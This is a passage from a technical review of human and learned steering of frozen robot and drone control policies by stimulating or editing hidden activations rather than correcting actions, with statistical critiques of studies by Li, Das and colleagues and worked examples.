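Arrivals and collisions can both increase because hitting a car or a traffic cone doesn't end the drive. A car that scrapes along a broken-down vehicle and then reaches its destination still counts as a success. Cost counts time steps in collision, not separate crashes, so an average of 0.80 over 20 drives means 16 time steps, which could be one long scrape or 16 brief knocks. The share of drives that reach the destination without touching anything would be easier to interpret.

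Li and colleagues also tried stimulation on two other PPO policies, one with a different activation function (ReLU) and one with six hidden layers of 128 units.

| PPO policy, with stimulation | Human involvement | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2 layers, tanh | 2.55 ± 0.35 | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| ReLU | 4.65 ± 0.3 | 0.35 ± 0.1 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |
| 6 layers | 4.88 ± 1.17 | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |

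They conclude that the method is "invariant" to the architecture, which is too strong. People could control both variants, but they had to press keys nearly twice as often, and the cost was seven to ten times higher. The table has no results for these two policies driving alone or with takeover, so we can't tell how much stimulation helped them. The ReLU result may simply be due to the fact that a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so a negative stimulation gives the next layer an input it never received in training. That would undermine the argument that one unit can control lane changes to both sides, which relied on the symmetry of tanh.

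### How much five drivers can show

If each person drove each map once per condition, every success rate for shared control comes from 100 drives, and the gap between 0.92 and 0.95 for the PPO policy is three drives. Chance would typically produce a gap of about that size even if the two methods were equally good. The improvement from 0.75 without help to 0.92 with takeover is much too large to be chance.

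The drives probably weren't independent. For the SAC policy with takeover, the success rate has zero spread, so all five people must have completed exactly 18 of the 20 maps. If each drive had a separate 10 percent chance of failing, this would happen about once in 500 experiments. More likely, everyone failed on the same two maps. If so, the scores depend heavily on a few hard maps, and testing on more maps would help more than recruiting more drivers.

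Some of the reported standard deviations don't fit the design. When a person drives 20 maps, their success rate is a multiple of 0.05. If five such rates average 0.95, either all are 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0, or at least one is higher and another lower, and the standard deviation is at least 0.03. The table gives 0.02 for the PPO policy with stimulation. Li and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but 0.02 would be possible if they were standard errors, which are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt 5$ here, or if the number of drives was different.

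If the spreads reported for cost are standard deviations, stimulation's advantage with the PPO policy is nearly four standard errors and its disadvantage with the SAC policy is about two. If the spreads are standard errors, the differences are only about two and one standard errors, respectively, and both could plausibly be noise.

The spread in takeover involvement is stranger because it is so small. People averaged 30.58 steps per drive, or about 612 steps over 20 maps, and a spread of 0.18 per drive means that the five people's totals typically differed from the average by fewer than four steps. That is less than 1 percent, compared with 23 percent when people drove alone. Five people who were free to decide when to take the controls would be unlikely to agree so closely. Perhaps they followed a fixed rule about when to take over, but Li and colleagues don't describe one.

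The choice of policy could also have favoured shared control. The results for policies driving alone are averages over five training runs, while the results with people are averages over people, and Li and colleagues don't say which of the five trained policies the people worked with. For some of their simulated walkers, they chose the best-performing policy for stimulation. If they did the same for driving, part of the improvement came from that choice. This would matter more for SAC, where the success rate of the policies alone had a spread of 0.12, than for PPO, where the spread was 0.03.

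Li and colleagues also don't report the order of the conditions or whether anyone had practice drives. A person was at the controls in seven conditions, all on the same 20 maps. If the same five people did all seven, they would have learned where the broken-down cars were, which would have helped whichever method came last. The usual solution is to give each participant a different order.

### Why the count of steps favours stimulation

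With the PPO policy, stimulation required one-twelfth as much human involvement as takeover. Most of this difference could arise because a stimulation key is latched, so its effect continues after the person lets go, while takeover requires input for the whole manoeuvre.

Suppose a broken-down car blocks the lane and getting around it takes 30 time steps. A person who steers around it by hand scores 30, while one who taps the lane-change key, waits, and taps the lane-following key scores 2, even if the car follows the same path and is under human influence for just as long. If the interface stimulated the unit only while the person held the key down, the score for the same manoeuvre would rise to about 30.

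The count is still a useful measure of how often a person's hands are busy, but Li and colleagues use it to measure how much human attention is needed, and it's a poor measure of that. If the drives were about as long as when people drove alone, stimulation required a key press on 0.6 percent of time steps, but in both conditions the person had to watch the road for the whole drive to know when to act.

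Two other studies measured workload by asking people. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 participants herded a swarm, either by driving a helper robot directly or by giving it ready-made movement commands. The commands lowered the average workload rating from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale, a worthwhile reduction of about a fifth, but far less than a factor of 12. According to the paper, people still had to monitor the shape of the flock and time each change of command.

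The joystick study by Zhou and colleagues shows that workload can rise even when input falls. In simulation, equal blending cut people's input by more than half but slightly raised their workload ratings, evidently because working against a robot can be more tiring than driving it, even with fewer commands. The agreement rule required more input than takeover but lowered workload slightly more.

A fair test of stimulation would therefore also report at least a workload rating from each participant and the share of time a unit is overwritten. That share is the proper counterpart to the time a person spends steering in takeover.

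### The missing comparison

When Li and colleagues moved from takeover to stimulation, they changed both where the person's command enters the policy and whether the command is latched.

| | Person keeps giving input | One key press is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Changing actions | 30.58 steps | not tested |
| Stimulating units | not tested | 2.55 steps |

These two results alone are not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from stimulating units. The most informative comparison to add would be a latched action command that uses the same keys and the same rules for ending a manoeuvre.

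An override for braking is easy to build. While the brake is on, a program replaces the policy's throttle output with a fixed braking value and leaves the steering to the policy. The car should then slow down and stay in its lane, as it does when Li and colleagues stimulate a unit related to speed.

A lane change could be nearly as simple. Suppose that the policy steers back towards the middle of its lane in proportion to its sideways distance $y$ from it, so that its steering is $-ky$. When the key is on, a program adds a constant $\delta$:

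$$\text{steering} = \delta - k\,y$$

On a straight road, the car settles where the total is zero, at $y = \delta/k$. If $k$ is 0.05 per metre and the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, setting $\delta$ to 0.175 moves the car over by one lane and holds it there. The policy's steering is still part of the total, so the car should also follow bends. A trained policy won't be this linear, and it might resist leaving its lane or react badly near the edge of the road. Stimulating a unit might do better in those situations, which an experiment could test.

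Stimulation could have an advantage over ordinary takeover because the policy keeps reacting to traffic during the manoeuvre. But the latched action commands would keep much of that advantage, since the brake key leaves steering to the policy and the lane-change key only adds to the policy's steering. If these commands matched stimulation in cost and success, there would be little reason to search a driving policy for units to stimulate.

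The takeover condition may also have been harder than necessary. Li and colleagues write that people used a keyboard in all their shared-control experiments, which suggests that the drivers also steered with keys during takeover. Having a driving licence does little to prepare someone for that. Difficulty with the keyboard would fit the results for people driving alone, who failed to arrive in 5 percent of drives and had a higher cost than people using takeover with either policy.

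### Steering a robot that can't see obstacles

Driving a car by hand is easy, so testing on a car favors action-level control. Stimulation should be most useful for controlling a legged robot.

Li and colleagues trained the simulated A1 robot to walk forward over bumpy ground as fast as it could. The policy received only the state of the robot's body, such as joint angles, torques and tilt. They then put the robot in a forest-like environment full of obstacles, where five people steered it by stimulating units related to turning and speed. For comparison, they trained another policy among the obstacles, with depth images as an extra input.

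| Method | Reward | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without vision, alone | 18.23 ± 10.55 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |
| Policy without vision, person stimulating units | 413.93 ± 93.33 | 16.94 ± 3.08 |
| Policy with vision, trained among obstacles | 445.47 ± 190.85 | 18.64 ± 6.45 |

With a person's help, the robot got more than two and a half times as far as it did without help, and almost as far as the policy with vision. The results vary so widely that the remaining gap of 1.7 means little. The person watched where the robot was going and chose the route, while the policy kept the legs moving. This result is better evidence for stimulation than the driving results are, because the policy had no turning command and had never needed to avoid anything.

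The baseline is very weak, however, because any control that could turn the robot even slightly would have improved on it. Without help, the robot covered almost the same distance every time, with a spread of 0.04, presumably because it walked into the same obstacle in each run and stayed there.

A stronger baseline would be a person steering a walking policy that has no vision but was trained to take turning commands. Comparing against it would show what people lose by having to work with a finished policy. The comparison with the vision policy doesn't measure this loss, because that policy needs no person once trained.

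Li and colleagues write that the robot needed only "a bit human effort", but they don't report a figure for human involvement in this experiment or how often the robot fell. Distance reflects falls only indirectly, since a robot that falls near the end of the course still scores well.

### What the participants said

Some participants told Li and colleagues that the four-legged robot was harder to work with than the car. The researchers attribute this to familiarity. People who drive have a good sense of which lane to choose and when to stop, and they could leave the details to the policy. On the bumpy terrain, some participants didn't consider how the ground would affect the robot's posture, which made commands such as stopping on a slope risky. Li and colleagues suggest that people would work better with such a policy if they already knew something about the task.

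If they are right, an operator has to learn both what each key does and when it is dangerous. For this robot, that means watching its pitch and the slope ahead before pressing stop. The simulator is a good place to learn this, because trainees can press stop at different points on a slope and see when the robot falls. Chan and Kao gave their participants up to three practice attempts before each robot-arm task. That may be enough for an arm that moves in the direction of the key, but probably not for a robot whose response depends on its stride and the ground.

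Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the controls were also worse. Stimulating a unit in the car can cause a bad lane change, while stimulating one in the walking robot can make it fall over, which is why there is an extra pitch unit for stopping. Training would help people with the car, but with the robot it would mostly teach them to work around a defect.

Falls should become rare with practice if unfamiliarity is the problem. If the controls are the problem, falls should level off at a rate that practice can't reduce, and even an expert should cause some. An experimenter could test this by having a few people practise for several hours and plotting their falls per session. The comments alone can't settle the question, because Li and colleagues only summarise them and don't state how many participants they came from.

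### How precisely a unit can turn a robot

The experiments above provide little evidence about how precise the control could be, because a person at a keyboard gives crude commands. The heading test on the ANYmal robot is more informative because a PID controller steered the robot, either through the policy's turning command or through the unit matched to yaw.

Stimulating the unit was about as precise as driving directly, but the response was slightly slower. It helps that the test used the same network for both, because the only difference is where the command enters.

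The test was easier for stimulation because ANYmal's policy had already learned to turn on command. Cassie's policy was trained only to walk forward, so precise control of ANYmal doesn't imply precise control of Cassie. But the turning command stayed at zero during stimulation, which told the policy to go straight and made the test harder. Other units presumably still carried that zero while the stimulated unit pushed the robot to turn, and this conflict may have slowed the response.

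Li and colleagues show the result as curves and give no numbers for the error or the delay. At 1 metre per second, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds means that the robot walks another 20 centimetres before it starts to turn, which could be enough to make it hit a tree. metadriverse's released code includes a script that runs the test in both versions, so anyone with the simulator could measure the delay, the overshoot and the remaining error.

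### Later studies with people

No later study appears to have had people control a robot or vehicle both directly and by changing a policy's activations. As of December 2026, the evidence comparing the two methods still comes from the five drivers in the 2022 study.

The closest case involves an operator but no comparison between people. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studies AwareVLN, a model that guides a robot through buildings by following written directions. The model sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move. Switching to the robot's fisheye camera in simulation reduced how often it did so from 12 to 3 percent of cases. Adding a steering vector raised the rate to 90 percent at a strength of 2 and 100 percent at a strength of 4, while random vectors had no such effect.

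On the physical robot, the model first ran without steering. If an operator saw that it had gone the wrong way with no way to recover, or was stuck in a loop, the operator turned on the steering vector at a strength of 3. The success rate rose from 37.2 to 74.4 percent. These percentages are consistent with 43 attempts, of which 16 succeeded without steering and another 16 after the operator stepped in.

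This protocol can only raise the success rate, because steering starts only after the model has failed. Some of the 16 rescued attempts might have succeeded if the robot had been given more time or steered with a random vector, and Makowski and colleagues don't report either comparison on the physical robot. An operator who can see that the robot has taken the wrong corridor could also turn it around directly. A comparison with direct control would show whether steering is less work or more reliable.

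In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people three ways to adjust a language-model chatbot's recommendations through its activations, including a slider from "budget" to "luxury". The results suggest that such controls can match recommendations to people's preferences better than written requests alone, though participants differed in how much control they wanted.

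Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, had 16 people revise texts with sliders that changed a model's activations. The program automatically found a direction for each slider from variation in the model's answers to the same request, and another language model labelled the directions. Compared with written requests to the same model, the sliders lowered mental demand, effort and frustration, and people felt about equally successful either way. Fifteen of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in words.

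That last finding might also apply to robots. Someone who doesn't know what a walking policy can do won't think to ask for tiptoeing, but could recognise it as useful after seeing it. The rest of the comparison applies poorly, because a writer can wait 15 seconds for a slider to take effect, compare the two versions and undo the change, while someone controlling a robot on a slope can do none of this. Neither study tested typing the text by hand, which is the writer's equivalent of taking over the robot's actions.

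A few robot interfaces resemble activation control but don't change hidden activations. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026), an operator moves a robot arm with six direction keys and can press another key to leave the next movement to the policy. A program turns each direction key into a rough movement, runs the policy's generating process backwards from it, and then has the policy rebuild the movement. In *SOE* (2025), people see several behaviours produced by varying a learned internal code and choose which ones the robot should explore. The paper reports that the robot learns from fewer attempts this way than when it explores by itself.

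Very little is known about how the two methods compare with a person at the controls, beyond the 2022 experiments. Most later comparisons use a program instead of a person. For example, Das and colleagues trained a second policy to edit their drone controller's activations at every time step.

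## Learned controllers compared: editing activations against correcting actions

Replacing the person with a program avoids the differences in practice and key presses that complicate the results from Li and colleagues' drivers. Two learned controllers can have the same reward, inputs and amount of practice, and differ only in whether they change the policy's activations or its actions. Comparing them can show which method makes a frozen policy easier to steer, but not which one people would find easier.

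Das and colleagues compared editing activations with correcting actions in their 2026 drone study. Their activation-editing method is called closed-loop affine activation editing (CLAE). In the study, eight quadrotors fly through a room full of obstacles, and each runs its own copy of a frozen policy that outputs four rotor thrusts. The policy had learned to reach a goal position without hitting anything, and the task was to make it do other things on the way.

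### One step of the edit

CLAE rewrites a layer of 30 activations as sparse features and selects a few that correlate with the behaviour to be steered. At every time step, a small second network, the controller, outputs a gain $m_j$ and an offset $c_j$ for each selected feature $\ell_j$:

$$\ell'_j = m_j\,\ell_j + c_j$$

The other features keep their values. The autoencoder turns the edited list back into 30 activations, and the policy's remaining layers compute the thrusts. Gains stay between 0.5 and 10, and offsets between −0.1 and 0.1. With three invented features, one step could look like this:

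| Feature | Before | Gain | Offset | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.5 | −0.05 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Suppose the three features act on two of the layer's units in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. The changes then add up to $(0.11, -0.22)$, so the first unit's activation rises by 0.11 and the second's falls by 0.22. At the next time step, the controller computes new gains and offsets from the drone's new state.

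The gain of 4 had no effect on feature B because B was inactive, so only the offset could raise it. Since no gain goes below 0.5, a gain can weaken a feature but can't switch it off.

The controller's inputs are the selected features and their recent history, its own previous edit, and some measurements for the task. To make a drone follow a reference velocity $v^\star$, for example, it receives the current velocity error, the position and the goal. PPO trains it on the reward

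$$r = -2\,\|v - v^\star\|_1 + 2\,r_{\text{stab}} - 50\,C,$$

where $r_{\text{stab}}$ is a term for stable flight and $C$ marks a crash.

The comparison controller learns a residual action, which is a bounded correction to the four thrusts. Das and colleagues gave it the same inputs, reward, training algorithm and number of practice steps as the activation-editing controller. Those inputs include the sparse features, so this controller also needs access to the policy's activations, although it changes only the output.

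### Speed, formation and cameras

In the velocity task, each drone has to follow a changing reference velocity while flying to its goal. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulated environments. The table includes three simpler ways of editing activations: a constant push along one feature, the linear-probe correction of Buurmeijer and colleagues, and a version of CLAE restricted to gains.

| Method | Velocity error | Drones that reached their goal safely |
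|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 0.322 m/s | 88.8% |
| Constant push | 0.305 m/s | 88.2% |
| Linear probe | 0.294 m/s | 83.6% |
| Learned gains only | 0.318 m/s | 86.1% |
| Learned residual actions | 0.269 m/s | 0.1% |
| CLAE | 0.085 m/s | 89.9% |

CLAE cut the error by almost three quarters, and slightly more drones reached their goal than without it. The residual controller cut the error by 16 percent but ruined navigation. With eight drones in each environment, about eight of its 8,000 drones reached their goal.

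The paper defines success as a drone ending within 0.8 metres of its goal in an episode without any collision. Das and colleagues must have computed something slightly different, because in the formation task 99.4 percent of CLAE's drones succeeded while only 98.5 percent of episodes were free of collisions. They probably counted only each drone's own collisions. If so, the 0.1 percent success rate means that nearly every drone failed individually, and collisions by a few drones can't have made the rest count as failures.

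For formation flying, the eight drones form two groups of four, and each group has to hold a square. The reward uses the average relative error of the six distances between the drones in a group. A perfect square with side $s^\star$ has four distances of $s^\star$ and two of $\sqrt2\,s^\star$, so

$$E = \frac16\left(\sum_{\text{4 shortest}}\frac{|d-s^\star|}{s^\star} + \sum_{\text{2 longest}}\frac{|d-\sqrt2\,s^\star|}{\sqrt2\,s^\star}\right).$$

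CLAE lowered the formation error from 0.280 to 0.086. If the reported error uses this formula, a distance that should be 1 metre was typically off by 28 centimetres before and 9 centimetres after.

The constant push failed at this task. The error rose to 0.466, only 22.3 percent of episodes were free of collisions, and no drone reached its goal safely. The drones ended an average of 3.7 metres from their goals. So intervening inside the network can also lead to a collapse like the residual controller's.

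The third task was to avoid surveillance cameras. The frozen policy has no input for cameras, so the controller received a small grid of distances to the edges of the watched areas. CLAE cut exposure from 3,597 to 1,151 per episode, measured as time steps in view summed over all drones and cameras. The share of drones that succeeded fell only slightly, from 92.4 to 91.2 percent, but the share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.9 to 4.5 percent. Where cameras covered most of the room, some drones stayed out of view by stopping short of their goals.

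### Which parts of the edit matter

Gains alone hardly steer, leaving the formation error at 0.276 and cutting camera exposure by only 4 percent. Offsets alone steer well but cause more collisions. Although an offset can move a feature by only 0.1, while a gain can multiply it by ten, an offset also works on inactive features, and a small push repeated at every time step can change a flight a great deal.

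It is less clear why gains make the offsets safer. Gains may help because they let the controller strengthen features already active in a given state, which may keep the layer closer to the patterns it produces in normal flight.

Editing activations inside the network does not by itself prevent collisions. The drones collided often when the controller could change all 30 activations freely. The distribution from which the controller samples its edits during training also matters. Das and colleagues used a Beta distribution, which is bounded. When they switched to a Gaussian, which is unbounded, or to a Gaussian squashed into a range, the edits left the region that the later layers handle reliably, and the drones crashed often.

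Passing the activations through the autoencoder without editing them changed little, so the improvement in formation comes from the edits. The policy lost much of its navigation skill when its weights were fine-tuned for formation flying. A penalty for moving away from the original policy can limit that kind of forgetting, so I think this result is stronger evidence against plain fine-tuning than against retraining in general.

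### Why the residual controller failed

Whatever CLAE does to the thrusts, an action correction could do as well. If $G$ stands for the layers after the edit, $h$ for the original activations and $\tilde h$ for the edited ones, the correction

$$a_r = G(\tilde h) - G(h)$$

produces exactly the same flight, provided that it fits within the bound. A correction of zero would have kept the frozen policy's 88.8 percent success. The collapse therefore doesn't show that action corrections can't steer these drones. Either the bound was badly chosen or the controller failed to learn good corrections in the time it had.

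*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) points out that a bound can be too tight, because a small correction can't reach a good action that lies far from the original one. But a very tight bound would have left navigation almost intact, so the bound here was evidently loose enough to damage it. The CLAE paper's appendix gives the limits on CLAE's gains and offsets but not the limit on the thrust correction. Training the residual controller with several limits would show whether an intermediate limit improves tracking and still gets the drones to their goals.

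The reward may have contributed, since in the velocity task it has no term for reaching the goal. CLAE preserved the ability to reach the goal under the same reward, presumably because the frozen layers after the edit still steer towards the goal and because its drones followed the reference closely.

Rotor thrusts are also a difficult place to learn by trial and error. Suppose a 30-gram drone is hovering, and a random correction raises the thrust on its left side by 5 percent and lowers it on the right by 5 percent. With the rotors 3 centimetres from the centre line, the torque $\tau$ is about 0.00044 newton metres. For a moment of inertia $I$ of 0.000015 kg m², the tilt after time $t$ is

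$$\theta = \tfrac12\,\frac{\tau}{I}\,t^2,$$

which comes to 8 degrees after 0.1 seconds and 34 degrees after 0.2 seconds if nothing opposes it. The frozen policy will oppose it, but a learner that keeps adding such corrections will spend much of its practice in failed flights. A random change to a well-chosen feature passes through layers that usually output workable combinations of thrusts.

*Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) gives a related reason for steering robot arms through an internal layer, namely that exploring in action space becomes inefficient when there are many actions to correct. That can't be the full explanation for a drone, which has only four thrusts. The need to change the thrusts together seems to matter more.

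People who work on residual learning have known for years that it needs care at the start. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), an early paper on the method, added corrections to a hand-designed controller and trained them with TD3 rather than PPO. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) describes a competition team that did use PPO to train a robot hand. The team held the correction at zero for the first million steps, while the program learned to estimate the value of the original controller's behaviour, and then started with very small corrections. *Policy Decorator* (2024) limits the size of the corrections and applies them only occasionally at first, then more often. Das and colleagues don't mention a warm-up or a near-zero start for their baseline.

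CLAE needed tuning too, as the crashes with a Gaussian show. Das and colleagues also chose the reward weights in preliminary runs, to get stable learning and good results. If they used CLAE in those runs, the weights suit CLAE. Using the same reward and algorithm for both methods is fair only if both had a similar chance of getting settings that work.

A stronger baseline would correct the thrusts in coordinated patterns, such as total lift and tilt, instead of rotor by rotor. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) does something similar for robot joints. It derives a few joint patterns from human corrections, and the learned residual can only combine those patterns. Another simple baseline would move the goal position that the policy receives, without directly changing the activations or thrusts. A program that keeps the goal a short distance ahead of each drone might control the drone's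 speed quite well. Das and colleagues don't include this baseline.

*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) provides some independent support for working inside the network. It compared two controllers on a robot that takes 54 joint values at each step. One added its correction to the joint positions, and the other added it to a compact internal code that a frozen decoder turns into joint positions. Both used TD3 with the same amount of practice and the same safety limits. Within 3,000 steps of practice, only the controller that changed the code reached full success on both tasks. However, that code was built to describe coordinated hand movements, whereas CLAE had to find its features in a finished policy.

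The drone results all come from one policy with a 30-number layer, tested in one simulator by one research group. Averaging over 1,000 environments removes most of the effect of chance in obstacle placement, but it doesn't account for chance in training. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different controllers from different random seeds, so several training runs per method would be more informative than another thousand environments.

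### Editing only when a collision is near

In *Latent Activation Editing*, the same group (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) had already edited this policy for a different purpose, which was to prevent its remaining collisions. They trained a classifier to recognise activations recorded within 250 time steps of a collision. The policy runs unedited unless the classifier flags the current activations. When it does, a second small network predicts what they will be 10 steps later on a flight that ends in a crash, and the program inserts the prediction. The frozen layers then respond as if the danger were a tenth of a second closer, so the drone should start to avoid it earlier.

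They tested this in 2,600 simulated layouts where the unedited policy had collided at least once:

| Edit to flagged activations | Total collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 5,623 |
| Compress and rebuild them (two methods) | 3,766 and 3,355 |
| Steer sparse features linked to danger | 2,896 |
| Insert the closest stored activations from before a crash | 2,678 |
| Insert a prediction 10 steps ahead | 583 |
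| Insert a prediction 30 steps ahead | 60,547 |
| Insert a prediction 10 steps ahead, including the drone's own motion | 67,951 |

The best version removed 90 percent of the collisions, and 2,175 flights (84 percent) had none. Part of that reduction may come from how Das and colleagues chose the layouts. Their simulator repeats a flight exactly, so any disturbance can make a drone miss an obstacle it would otherwise have hit. Just compressing and rebuilding the activations removed 33 to 40 percent of collisions, which suggests this effect is considerable. But that is far less than 90 percent, and the improvement persisted in ten further runs with random noise switched on.

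Although there were fewer collisions, the share of drones that reached their goals without one rose only from 58 to 64 percent. At least 84 percent of drones had no collision, so at least a fifth of all drones must have avoided collisions without reaching their goals.

The last row of the table helps explain why editing a whole layer goes wrong. Part of this layer encodes each drone's own motion, and the rest encodes its neighbours and obstacles. Inserting predictions for only the neighbours and obstacles made the drones more cautious. Inserting them for each drone's own motion as well gave the later layers false information about that motion, and the drones lost control.

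In 2025 the researchers concluded that sparse autoencoders were poorly suited to steering policies, since results varied greatly with the settings and the choice of features. A year later they used sparse autoencoders as the basis for CLAE. The earlier problems may have come from the steering rule rather than the autoencoders, because in the formation task a fixed rule also did badly, while a learned rule that depended on the state did well.

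*Latent Activation Editing* doesn't show whether editing activations works better than correcting actions, because every alternative in the table edits activations. The researchers argue that a safety filter on the actions would need too much computation and too accurate a model of the surroundings, but they didn't test one.

Researchers have flown both methods on Crazyflie drones, which are so small that all the computing has to fit on a microcontroller. The two networks of the 2025 method have fewer than 10,000 parameters and add less than a millisecond per step. With the edits, four drones crossed a room and reached their goals in layouts where the unedited policy hit obstacles. For CLAE, the researchers flew only the formation task, with a controller trained entirely in simulation. The unedited policy split the group around an obstacle in the middle, and CLAE kept the group together.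 These flights show that both methods run on real hardware, but there were too few flights to tell how often the methods work.

### Giving the controller to a person

A person could not make CLAE's edits by hand, because five selected features, eight drones and 100 time steps a second would require 8,000 gains and offsets every second. But a person could easily set the controller's target. The velocity controller takes a reference velocity, which could come from a joystick, and the formation controller takes the side length of the square, which could come from a slider.

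This would work only within the range of targets the controller was trained on. If those targets changed smoothly, nobody knows how the drones would respond to a joystick that jumps from full speed forwards to full speed backwards. Changing the side length would also have unpredictable effects if training used a single value, just as Cassie's policy couldn't learn what its command input meant because that input never changed. Das and colleagues also give no guarantee that the edited system stays stable.

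For the operator, the resulting policy takes commands much like one retrained to do so. An engineer still has to write a reward and train a controller for each behaviour, so the method saves little design work. Its advantage is that the original weights don't change, so switching off the controller immediately restores the original policy.

People can also show when help is needed. *When, Where, and What to Correct* uses people's interventions to train a gate that controls when the learned correction may act. A gate trained on moments when people were already correcting the robot never opened in ten runs of the unaided policy, probably because the policy never reached those states. A gate trained on the moments just before people stepped in opened in all ten. The same kind of gate could control when an activation edit is applied, filling the role of the collision classifier for problems that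 a simulator can't label.
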